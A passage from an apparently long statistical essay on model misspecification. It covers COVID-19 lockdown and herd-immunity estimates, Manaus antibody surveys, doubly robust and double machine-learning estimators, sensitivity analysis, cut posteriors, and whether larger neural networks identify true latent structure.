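Measuring one of the hidden variables helps, as does knowing a parameter, such as the average recovery time, from other research. The team calculated how much a parameter change affects the data by adding up one term for each measured variable. No term can be negative, so measuring another variable never makes a change harder to detect. Gallo and colleagues suggested antibody surveys as one way to estimate the share of infections without symptoms, but noted that such surveys may not be available early in an outbreak.

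### What slowed the spread in Europe

Estimating the effect of restrictions also requires knowing what would have happened without them. Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate *R*ₜ, the average number of people each case infects at a given time. They found that it had fallen from about 3.8 before the restrictions to 0.66, and that lockdowns had reduced it by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%).

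The evidence for the overall fall in *R*ₜ is strong. Flaxman and colleagues estimated an *R*ₜ of 0.68 for France, and other researchers using hospital records estimated 0.67. For Germany, Flaxman and colleagues estimated 0.71, and an estimate from reported cases was 0.76. The starting value is less certain because, as in the SIR example, assuming a shorter time between one infection and the next gives a lower reproduction number.

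The evidence that lockdowns caused the fall is weaker, because *R*ₜ in the model can change only on days when a government introduces a measure, and it changes immediately. If people had gradually become more cautious on their own, the model would have had to attribute the resulting fall to one of the measures. Critics who compared the model with two other versions of it made this objection, and added that it would misattribute a fall caused by growing immunity in the same way.

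The model also assumes that a measure has the same proportional effect in every country, except for the last measure introduced in each country, whose effect is adjusted separately. In most countries the last measure was a lockdown, but deaths also fell in Sweden, which did not have one. The model accounted for this by giving Sweden's ban on public events a 71% effect on *R*ₜ, though it gave the same kind of ban an effect of less than 2% in the other ten countries.

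Another group of critics ran the published code with a different measure listed as Sweden's last, and the model then attributed most of the fall in transmission to that measure. Which measure came last is debatable. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. It moved older students' classes online but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. The death data showed that transmission in Sweden had fallen, but not which measure, if any, was responsible.

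Flaxman and colleagues had acknowledged that governments introduced measures too close together for the model to separate most of their effects. They maintained that lockdowns were an exception, and reported that when they estimated the effect of lockdown separately for each country that had one, it remained large in all of them. That check addresses the assumption that a measure has the same effect in every country, but not the assumption that behaviour changes only when governments act.

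Other methods have produced smaller estimates. A Bayesian analysis of measures introduced by the end of May 2020 found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing face-to-face businesses each reduced transmission considerably, but that adding a stay-at-home order made comparatively little difference. Differing definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since a lockdown usually closes businesses as well as keeping people at home.

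A different approach is to compare places that adopted a measure with places that did not. The blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) discusses a study that used Sweden and South Korea as comparisons for eight countries with mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures. Growth in cases slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries, including both comparison countries, and the study found no clear additional benefit from the mandatory measures. But it had only two comparison countries, and its result does not rule out a benefit.

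*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on American data. Methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of interventions, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. Even comparisons between places can mislead, since governments tend to act when cases are rising. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* lists this problem and the difficulty of randomly assigning most measures.

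Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimated the combined effect of each set of measures over time. They explain that interactions between measures, growing immunity, new variants and the seasons make the effects hard to interpret. More data on deaths under the same set of measures would not separate the effects of individual measures. Researchers would need data from places or periods in which the measures changed separately, and some record of what people were already doing voluntarily.

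### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

The best-known result from Flaxman and colleagues was that interventions had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May (95% interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). They calculated how many people would have died if *R*ₜ had stayed at its starting value. The 11 countries had about 375 million inhabitants. If the virus kills about 1% of the people it infects, 3.1 million more deaths would mean about 310 million more infections, so in their calculation the epidemic reaches most of the population within a few months.

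No country's death records could confirm what would have happened in such an epidemic. Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario "illustrative only" and expected that people would have reduced their contacts even without government orders, which would have lowered the number of deaths. They also noted that the model left out the additional deaths that would occur if hospitals ran out of critical-care beds, which would have raised the number. The interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million accounts for neither possibility.

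The public heard fewer of these qualifications. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was "clear to us" that the interventions had saved about 3.1 million lives. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the research in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

### Herd immunity when people differ

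The basic SIR model assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally likely to catch the virus from each one. But people who have more contacts or are more susceptible tend to catch it first. The people not yet infected are then less likely to catch it, so the epidemic slows sooner than the model predicts.

One common way to represent this is to let susceptibility follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Let *c* be the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. If *s* is the share of people still susceptible, then

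$$R_t=R_0\,s^{\,1+c^2},\qquad \text{threshold}=1-R_0^{-1/(1+c^2)}.$$

With an *R*₀ of 3, the herd-immunity threshold is 67% if everyone is the same, 42% if *c* is 1, and 20% if *c* is 2.

Gabriela Gomes and colleagues fitted models of this kind to outbreaks in 2020. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a review that argued against lockdowns, reports their estimate of around 10% to 20% for the herd immunity threshold. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, included differences in age and social activity and estimated a threshold of about 40%. They warned that infections would surge again if governments eased strict measures too quickly.

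Death data alone cannot determine how much people vary. Suppose *R*₀ is 3, and infections stop growing under restrictions when 20% of people have caught the virus. If everyone is the same, immunity has reduced *R*ₜ only to 2.4, so the restrictions must have cut transmission by nearly 60%. If *c* is 2, immunity alone has reduced *R*ₜ to just below 1, and the restrictions have had no effect. Lifting the restrictions would cause a large second wave in the first case and none in the second.

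A model can forecast deaths more accurately than another and still be wrong about why an epidemic slowed. When other researchers refitted the European death data with a model that allowed for variation between people, it matched the deaths better than the Imperial model and predicted deaths over the next 14 days more accurately. It also implied that interventions had averted fewer deaths. But variation between people and gradual changes in behaviour can both slow an epidemic, so a model that includes only one of them may forecast well by attributing the other's effect to it.

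Measuring variation in susceptibility directly would help, but *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling* (Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér, 2023) describes this as almost impossible. The paper also shows that, for modelling purposes, this variation is equivalent to making a fixed share of the population completely immune from the start. A good fit from a model that assumes an immune share therefore does not show that anyone was immune.

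### Antibodies in Manaus

A large epidemic with little effective control can test the low thresholds. Manaus, a Brazilian city of more than two million people, had one in the spring of 2020. Buss and colleagues tested blood donations from each month between February and October. After correcting for the test's errors and for the age and sex of donors, they estimated that 52.5% of people had antibodies in June, well above 20%. The epidemic had been shrinking since late April, but the team could not tell how many people had been infected by then, because the estimates ranged from 5% to 46%. People had also reduced their contacts in March, so immunity was not the only possible reason for the decline.

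By October, only 25.8% of donors tested positive. Cumulative infections cannot fall, so the drop had to come from the test or the sample. In patients who gave blood twice, antibody levels halved about every 106 days. The test detected 92% of patients who had recently been in hospital, but only 80% of milder cases after 50 days or more. It found 103 infections in 1,000 donations from São Paulo, and a second test, less affected by antibody decline, found 30 more that the first had missed.

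Correcting for lost antibodies requires another model. Buss and colleagues assumed that people stop testing positive at a rate that declines exponentially with time since recovery, and that Manaus had few new infections in July and August. They estimated that 76% of people had caught the virus by October (95% interval 67% to 98%), but advised caution because the result depended on the assumed pattern of decline.

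São Paulo illustrates this dependence because the share of people testing positive for antibodies stayed at about 14% there from June to October. If 10% of those people stopped testing positive each month, new infections must have added 1.4% of the population to the positive group each month, or 5.6% over four months. If 20% stopped testing positive, the four-month figure would be 11.2%. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Buss and colleagues put the total share infected in São Paulo by October at 29%, about twice the share with antibodies.

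Antibody estimates also depend on who is tested and which test is used. A June survey of 250 randomly chosen people in Manaus found antibodies in only 14%, but it used a less sensitive test and was too small to give a reliable figure for the city. The sample of blood donors was much larger but not random. Donors were all between 16 and 69, and people recently diagnosed with COVID-19 could not donate.

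A second wave followed, and deaths in the surrounding state in January 2021 were almost double those of May 2020, according to *Deciphering Multifactorial Correlations of COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality in the Brazilian Amazon*. If 76% of people in Manaus had caught the virus and remained immune, the epidemic could have grown again only if *R*₀ was above 4.2, but Buss and colleagues had used values of 2.5 to 3. The 76% estimate may have been too high, or immunity may have faded. The virus had also changed. *Effectiveness of CoronaVac among healthcare workers* reports that a new variant, Gamma, accounted for 66% of sequenced samples at the January peak.

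The second wave shows that the low thresholds were a poor guide to whether a city was safe. It does not show that they were wrong for the original virus, because they were calculated on the assumption that infection gave lasting protection. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes later developed formulas that allow for both variation and reinfection, in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (2022).

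*Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* estimated with a model that 77% of people in Manaus had been infected by May 2021, after the second wave. Buss and colleagues had estimated almost the same share for seven months earlier. The two estimates cannot both be right unless almost everyone who caught the virus in the second wave had already had it.

Testing the same people repeatedly can separate new infections from fading antibodies better than testing different people each month. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, linked samples from 2,747 repeat donors. They counted an infection if a donor's antibody level rose at least sixfold or crossed a fixed threshold. Suspected COVID-19 hospitalisations per infection were about 4.1 times higher in the second wave than in the first.

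Linked samples can still miss infections, because antibodies could rise and fade between two donations, and the study did not adjust for this. If the study missed a larger share of infections in the second wave, the true ratio would be below 4.1. Most donors were men, who caught the virus more often than women, so the results may not apply to the whole city.

### Deciding before the surveys were ready

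Modellers often stated the uncertainties that critics later emphasised. Lourenço and colleagues presented rival fits and called for the survey that could distinguish between them. Flaxman and colleagues listed their main assumptions and tested several alternatives. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies*, a 2020 statement of open problems, warned that data on herd immunity were very limited and that reaching the threshold would not mean the epidemic was over.

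The published ranges, however, usually covered only the uncertainty within one model. When the Imperial team released its first European results in March 2020, Swapnil Mishra said in Imperial College London's *Coronavirus measures may have already averted up to 120,000 deaths across Europe* that the analysis considered "thousands of plausible scenarios and counterfactuals". But every scenario in a Bayesian analysis of this kind comes from the same model class. The model published that June had no scenarios in which people could become more cautious before a government acted.

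Governments also could not wait for better evidence. An epidemic that doubles every three and a half days grows 64-fold in three weeks, less time than most antibody surveys take. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) describe early projections of an uncontrolled epidemic as crucial for policy. Gallo and colleagues likewise defend epidemic models as a way to explore scenarios that nobody could otherwise examine.

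Some decisions did not depend on the missing information. In the first table, an uncontrolled epidemic infects 94% of people under one pair of rates and 80% under the other, so a government that wanted to prevent a very large epidemic had reason to act in either case. But halving contacts would be enough under only one of the pairs. The fatality rate mattered even more for deciding how much disruption to accept. If 80% of a city of two million people caught the virus, 16,000 would die at a fatality rate of 1% and 1,600 at 0.1%.

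## Estimators that tolerate some false assumptions

An analyst who wants to estimate one number, such as a treatment's average effect, often has to model other things too, such as how survival depends on age. Statisticians call these *nuisance functions*, and errors in estimating them can cause errors in the final estimate. A reader of Steinhardt's essay suggested that people worried about misspecification look at estimators that limit the effect of these errors. The best known, called *doubly robust* estimators, use two auxiliary models and converge to the right answer if either one is correct.

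### One correction from two models

Let *X* stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, *T* for treatment (1 or 0) and *Y* for the outcome. Let *e*(*X*) be the propensity score, the probability that a patient with characteristics *X* is treated, and μ(*X*) the average outcome such patients would have if treated. The analyst's estimates of these functions are *ê* and *m̂*. The methods below assume that *X* includes everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and that no kind of patient is certain to be treated or certain to go untreated.

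The analyst could use *m̂* alone, by predicting everyone's outcome under treatment and averaging the predictions. Or the analyst could use *ê* alone, by weighting patients as in the earlier HIV example. In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors Are Not Always Observed* (1994), Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced a family of estimators that combine the two. For the average outcome if everyone were treated, the *augmented inverse-probability-weighted* (AIPW) estimator is

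$$\hat\mu_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat m(X_i)+\frac{T_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the prediction. The second estimates the prediction error from the treated patients, whose outcomes are on record, and weights each patient's error by 1/*ê* so that the treated group represents everyone. The analyst does the same for the untreated, with 1 − *T* and 1 − *ê* in place of *T* and *ê*, and subtracts the result.

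Among patients with characteristics *X*, a share *e* receive the treatment and their average prediction error is μ − *m̂*. The correction therefore adds (*e*/*ê*)(μ − *m̂*) on average, when it should add μ − *m̂*. The difference is the bias:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(e-\hat e)(\mu-\hat m)}{\hat e}\right].$$

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either model is correct.

Suppose patients fall into two strata of equal size. Doctors treat 20% of patients in the first stratum and 80% in the second. The average outcome in the first stratum is 2 with treatment and 1 without it. In the second, it is 4 with treatment and 3 without it, so the true effect is 1 in both strata. But most treated patients come from the second stratum, where outcomes are better. The average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 for treated patients and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for untreated patients, so the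 raw difference is 2.2.

An outcome model that ignores the strata predicts 3.6 for everyone under treatment. With the correct treatment probabilities, the estimated errors are 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 in one stratum and 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 in the other. They average −0.6, which lowers the estimated average under treatment to its true value of 3. The same calculation raises the untreated average from 1.4 to 2, so the estimated effect is 1. If the analyst instead assumes a treatment probability of 0.5 for everyone, the weighted errors of −0.64 and 0.64 cancel, and the estimated effect stays at 2.2.

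| | Outcome model uses the strata | Outcome model ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment probability 0.5 for everyone | 1 | 2.2 |

Partly correcting both models also reduces the bias. If the analyst halves every error in both, by using treatment probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 and outcome predictions halfway between the original ones and the truth, the bias falls from 1.2 to about 0.39. The improved outcome model alone would have a bias of 0.6.

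### Two wrong models

Usually both models are somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated this case for estimating a population average when half of the outcomes are missing. The problem has the same form as before, because the outcomes that untreated patients would have had with treatment are also missing. The true average was 210, but people with recorded outcomes averaged 200. The analyst in the simulation was given curved transformations of the variables that determined the outcomes, so a straight-line outcome model and a standard model of who responds were both false. Both models still seemed to fit reasonably well. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and a plot of its errors showed little sign that it was wrong.

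The table gives the root-mean-square error over 1,000 simulated samples, with both models wrong.

| Method | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Weighting alone | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| AIPW | 13.0 | 157.2 |
| Outcome model fitted with weights | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Outcome model with propensity groups added | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The last three methods are at least approximately doubly robust, but none did better than the outcome model alone. AIPW was nearly unbiased when either model was correct, but when both were wrong, it did far worse with the larger samples.

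This happens because the bias formula divides by *ê*. A person whose estimated probability is close to zero gets an enormous weight, which multiplies any error in predicting that person's outcome. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found a sample of 1,000 in which one person should have had a weight of about 39 but received 17,068. The AIPW estimate for that sample was −2,213. They warned that a handful of such samples can dominate a simulated average, so the figure of 157 is unreliable. But the median error, which rare samples barely affect, also rose in Kang and Schafer's results, from 3.5 to 5.3.

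Robins and colleagues argued that no estimator is dependable when weights vary this much, and that the outcome model had done well through luck or "cherry-picking". They kept the same simulated population but swapped the missing and observed outcomes. When both models were wrong and the sample had 1,000 people, the outcome model alone had a typical error of 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for five doubly robust estimators.

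Kang and Schafer replied in *Rejoinder* (2007) that they had modelled the simulation on a real study of dieting and had expected it to favour double robustness. They explained that the outcome model predicted poorly for many individuals, but its errors for people with missing outcomes nearly cancelled out. They did not recommend relying on this cancellation. In another version of the simulation, a plot of the model's errors against the estimated propensities showed an obvious misfit. After they added a flexible function of the propensity to the outcome model, the model's typical error was only 1.3.

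The two sides disagreed more about emphasis than about practice. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, described a dispute between a "likelihood-oriented" school, which concentrates on modelling outcomes, and a "weighting-based" one. They also suggested a hybrid that uses weights for people with moderate propensities and predictions for people with very small ones. Kang and Schafer liked this idea.

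Robins and colleagues proposed fitting many treatment models and many outcome models, then comparing the estimates from every pair. The estimates from a correct treatment model should agree whichever outcome model it is paired with, as they do in the top row of the two-strata table. But when the weights are highly variable, the data may be too weak to reveal disagreement. They also described estimators that stay consistent if any one of a longer list of models is correct. These estimators converge more slowly and so give wider intervals, which they considered a fairer measure of the uncertainty.

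### Machine learning for the auxiliary models

An analyst who distrusts simple formulas can let a machine-learning method estimate the nuisance functions. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, explain two ways in which this can go wrong, using the model

$$Y=\theta T+g(X)+U,\qquad T=e(X)+V,$$

where θ is the effect of interest and *U* and *V* are noise.

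One problem is that flexible methods deliberately smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which biases them. If the analyst subtracts an estimate *ĝ* from the outcomes and regresses the rest on treatment, that bias passes straight into θ. *Double machine learning* also predicts the treatment, and uses only the part of it that the prediction leaves unexplained, *V̂* = *T* − *ê*(*X*):

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat V_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \hat V_i\,T_i}.$$

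The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in *ê* and *ĝ*, as in AIPW. Suppose each error shrinks as *n*^−0.3, more slowly than sampling error, which shrinks as *n*^−0.5. With a million records, each nuisance error is about 0.016, or 16 times the sampling error of 0.001. Their product is about 0.00025, a quarter of the sampling error. Confidence intervals that ignore the bias will be nearly right, and they will improve as the data grow. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to average treatment effects in observational data.

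The other problem is overfitting. A very flexible outcome model can memorise every treated patient's outcome. The errors *Y* − *m̂* in the AIPW formula are then all zero, so the correction vanishes even if the model predicts badly for everyone else. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by never using a model to make predictions for the records it was fitted on. The analyst splits the records in half, fits the nuisance functions on one half and applies the formula to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates, so every record contributes to the final estimate.

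Neither step ensures that the nuisance estimates are accurate enough. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) revisits a study of how the pay offered for online tasks affects how quickly someone accepts them. The nuisance functions had to account for the text of each task's description, and different reasonable choices of learning method led to substantively different conclusions.

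### The best possible guarantee

Someone might hope for a cleverer formula whose bias is smaller than a product of two errors. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, studied what is possible when an analyst treats the learning method as a black box. The analyst has a limit on the average error of each nuisance estimate, say δ_e and δ_m, but no information about the shape of the true functions. For a quantity closely related to a treatment effect, the average covariance of treatment and outcome among similar people, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than some constant times

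$$\delta_e\,\delta_m+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Jin and Syrgkanis proved a similar result for the average treatment effect in 2024, and *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) extended it to the effect θ in the model above when treatment is binary. Doubly robust estimators achieve these rates, so they are optimal in this setting up to a constant factor.

Knowing more about the nuisance functions can sometimes improve estimates. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) considers improvements that are possible if these functions are smooth. However, *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) shows that knowing that both functions are approximately linear and depend on only a few variables does not improve the rate guaranteed in the worst case if the limits on the errors stay the same.

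These guarantees cover the worst case and don't establish whether δ_e and δ_m are small. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (2026) separates two parts of a nuisance error. *Stochastic error* comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. *Approximation error* is the distance between the truth and the best function in the model class, so this part is due to misspecification. If both nuisance models have approximation errors, as in the bottom right of the two-strata table, a million more patients may not reduce the bias.

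### Why a Bayesian may ignore the treatment probabilities

A strict Bayesian has no obvious place for a propensity score. The likelihood of one patient's record is

$$p(x)\;\times\;e(x)^{t}\,[1-e(x)]^{1-t}\;\times\;p(y\mid x,t).$$

The treatment probabilities appear only in the middle factor and the outcomes only in the last. If the two are independent under the prior, they are also independent under the posterior, so learning the exact treatment probabilities does not change the Bayesian's beliefs about outcomes.

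*Toward a Curse of Dimensionality Appropriate (CODA) Asymptotic Theory for Semi-Parametric Models* (Robins and Ritov, 1997) showed that this can lead to wrong estimates when patients have so many recorded characteristics that no two are alike. Suppose each patient in the earlier example has a unique genetic code instead of a stratum label. Half of all codes have a treatment probability of 0.2 and an average treated outcome of 2, and the other half have a probability of 0.8 and an average of 4. The experimenters chose the probabilities, so the analyst knows them exactly. A Bayesian whose prior treats outcomes as unrelated to these probabilities, and who has no other way to relate one code to another, will regard the treated patients as a fair sample of all codes. As patients accumulate, the posterior for the average outcome under treatment will settle on 3.6 instead of 3, and the estimated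 effect will settle on 2.2, whereas weighting by the known probabilities gives an effect of 1.

Robins and Ritov showed that no method that ignores the probabilities can guarantee a good estimate in problems of this kind, while simple weighting can.

A Bayesian can reply that the prior was at fault. If patients with better prospects may be more likely to receive treatment, the prior should allow outcomes to depend on the treatment probability. That would fix the example, but few analysts would think to do it if they looked only at the likelihood. Kang and Schafer, who are sympathetic to modelling outcomes, agreed that treatment probabilities drop out of the likelihood. But they wrote that analysts ignore these probabilities "at our peril", because they help to reveal a bad outcome model.

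Recent work builds the dependence into the prior. *Semiparametric Bayesian Causal Inference* (Ray and van der Vaart, 2020) adds a term λ/*ê*(*x*) to the outcome model, where λ has its own prior. In the example, the formula 4.67 − 0.53/*e* gives the correct averages of 2 and 4, so the data can move the posterior to the right answer. *Double Robust Bayesian Inference on Average Treatment Effects* (Breunig, Liu and Yu, 2025) also shifts the posterior by an estimated correction like the one in AIPW. The resulting intervals are provably accurate in large samples even if one nuisance function is hard to estimate, as long as the other is easy enough.

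Small estimated probabilities can still cause large errors. Kang and Schafer tested a non-Bayesian method that adds 1/*ê* to the outcome model, and when both models were wrong, its typical error in samples of 1,000 people was about 230,000. A prior that keeps λ small should limit such errors, but it also limits the correction.

### Unrecorded confounders and mislabelled outcomes

All of these methods assume that the analyst has recorded every confounder. Suppose nobody recorded the strata in the original example. Half of the patients received treatment, and outcomes averaged 3.6 with treatment and 1.4 without it. A treatment model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 and an outcome model that predicts these two averages are then both exactly right for the recorded data, and the doubly robust estimate is 2.2.

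Andrews and colleagues point out that treatment can fail to be random in ways that no statistical test could detect. In their example, everyone on one side of the median response to a treatment always receives a dose of zero, so the data contain no information about how strongly those people would respond. Ahrens and colleagues say that double machine learning cannot replace reasoning about such assumptions, as the earlier comparison with Facebook's advertising experiments illustrates.

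These estimators also don't correct for a variable that measures something other than what its label says. Suppose a vaccine halves the share of people infected, from 6.7% to 3.3%, and researchers measure infection with the imperfect test from the earlier prevalence example (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.95). The share testing positive falls from 10% to 7.5%. A doubly robust estimator can accurately recover this 25% reduction in positive tests, but anyone who reads "positive test" as "infected" will conclude that the vaccine is half as effective as it is.

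### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces the assumption of no unrecorded confounding with a range of assumptions about how strong it is. In a simple version, a hidden yes-or-no factor raises the outcome by γ, and its share is higher by δ among treated people than among untreated ones. If the factor does not change the treatment's effect, then

$$\text{true effect}=\text{estimated effect}-\gamma\delta.$$

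The unrecorded stratum in the example raises the outcome by 2 and includes 80% of treated patients but 20% of untreated ones. Subtracting the correction, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, turns the estimate of 2.2 into the true effect of 1. An analyst who doesn't know about the stratum can still calculate that, with δ at 0.6, a hidden factor would have to raise the outcome by about 3.7 to account for the whole estimate. If experts are confident that γ is between −2 and 2 and δ between −0.6 and 0.6, the effect is between 1.0 and 3.4. This range depends on the experts' judgment, but it is more useful than assumption-free bounds and reflects uncertainty that a single number would leave out.

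The approach helped to settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s some statisticians suggested that a hidden trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop the disease. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) replied that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking has no effect, such a trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found a trait like that.

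Weaker associations are easier to explain away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a summary called the *E-value*. For a risk ratio *R* above 1 it is

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)},$$

and for a ratio below 1 the analyst uses 1/*R* instead. The observational studies of hormone therapy found 0.66 times the usual risk of heart disease, which gives an E-value of 2.4. A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit if its associations with hormone use and with heart disease were both risk ratios of about 2.4. The calculation doesn't show whether such a factor exists, and it does not cover other problems, such as those studies' failure to count early heart attacks.

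### Keeping a doubtful model away from good data

Sometimes an analyst trusts one part of a model much more than another. An ordinary Bayesian analysis fits all the parts together, so a false assumption in one can distort conclusions about the rest.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 samples from people who were never infected, and 50 come back positive. The test's specificity is therefore about 95%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. A survey then tests 10,000 residents, and 10% are positive. The analyst knows that the sensitivity is 0.8 but takes a prevalence of 2% from a doubtful epidemic model. At that prevalence, true positives make up only 1.6% of the sample, so the survey implies a specificity of about 91.4%. Because the survey is ten times as large as the laboratory study, the joint posterior is centered near 92%, more than four standard errors below the laboratory's direct measurement.

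A *cut posterior* prevents this. Let φ be the quantity that the trusted part of the model estimates from data *Z*, and θ the unknowns in the doubtful part, which has data *W*. The ordinary posterior is *p*(φ | *Z*, *W*) *p*(θ | φ, *W*). The cut posterior leaves *W* out of the first factor:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\phi,\theta)=p(\phi\mid Z)\;p(\theta\mid\phi,W).$$

Uncertainty about φ still carries over to θ, but the doubtful part of the model can no longer alter φ. In the example, specificity stays at 95%. With a prevalence of 2%, the analyst would expect 6.5% of residents to test positive. The survey found 10%, so the epidemic model is probably the source of the error. If the analyst instead estimates prevalence from the survey, the result is 6.7%.

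Analysts can make the same cut between the two models in a Bayesian treatment-effect study, so that a bad outcome model cannot distort the estimated treatment probabilities. But a cut throws away information if the doubtful part was correct. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, developed a compromise that gives the doubtful part a limited influence, which the analyst can adjust. A cut also does not protect against errors in the part the analyst chose to trust. If the laboratory's samples had come from people unlike the city's residents, the 95% specificity could be wrong for the survey, and the cut would prevent the survey data from correcting it.

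## Whether more data and larger models recover the true structure

Robust estimators limit the damage from a false model. A more ambitious hope is to avoid false models altogether by training a very large neural network on an enormous amount of data. The argument for this has three premises. A large enough model class contains the true model, training on enough data finds the member of the class that fits best, and that member is unique apart from harmless differences such as the order of its variables. The conclusion is that a network that predicts well enough must have the same internal structure as the process that produced the data.

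A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They argue that the more tasks a network must do well, the fewer representations will work, and that a larger model class is more likely to contain the best representation, if there is one. They also argue that larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions. Their argument depends on this bias because, as they acknowledge, two networks can give the same answers on the training data and still have different representations.

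Large networks can closely approximate most distributions of observed variables, and training usually finds a good fit, if not the best one. It is much harder to defend the assumption that only one structure of hidden variables and causes fits a given distribution.

### What a larger model class takes away

Suppose two people are talking in a room with two microphones, and an analyst wants to recover their voices from the recordings, treating each moment of sound as a separate record. The voices are latent variables, which the analyst assumes are independent. If each microphone picks up only one voice, and each voice is a normally distributed signal with a variance of 1, the recordings *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent normal variables. But they would have exactly the same distribution if each microphone picked up an equal mix of two voices, *a* and *b*:

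$$x_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad x_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The first model predicts that one microphone would go silent if one person left the room, while the second predicts that both would become quieter.

Voices are easier to separate when their signals are not normally distributed. If the analyst assumes that each microphone adds the voices in fixed proportions, the recordings determine both voices, apart from their order and scale. But real microphones distort sound, so this assumption may be false. A cautious analyst might instead fit a neural network that allows any smooth mixing.

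The larger class contains the true model but no longer identifies the voices, because it drops the assumption of fixed proportions, which was false but made them identifiable. If we stretch the scale of each voice until its values follow a normal distribution, mix the pair as in the formula above, and then undo the stretching, we get two independent signals. Each has the same distribution as one of the original voices but is a blend of both. The network can adjust its mixing function to compensate and fit the recordings equally well with these blends, however long the recordings are. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) published impossibility results of this kind.

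Recording another variable can restore identification. Suppose the analyst also notes the time, and one person talks more loudly in the morning, which raises the variance of that voice from 1 to 4. If each microphone picks up one voice, the variance rises to 4 on one microphone and stays at 1 on the other. An equal mix could not produce this pattern, because it always gives both microphones the same variance. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that an extra variable like the time of day can identify latent variables even when the mixing is complicated, provided that the distributions of the latent variables change enough with the extra variable. The analyst still has to assume that the room and the microphones stay the same all day.

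### Networks that make the same predictions

Many language models and image classifiers share a form that makes their representations easier to identify. They calculate the probability of an output *y*, such as the next word, from an input *x*, such as the text so far, as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's representation of the input, *g*(*y*) is a list of numbers for each possible output, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem about such models from Roeder and colleagues (2021) and others. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, then under a mild condition each model's representation is a linear transformation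 of the other's.

The proof compares each output with a reference output *y*₀, which makes the denominators cancel:

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

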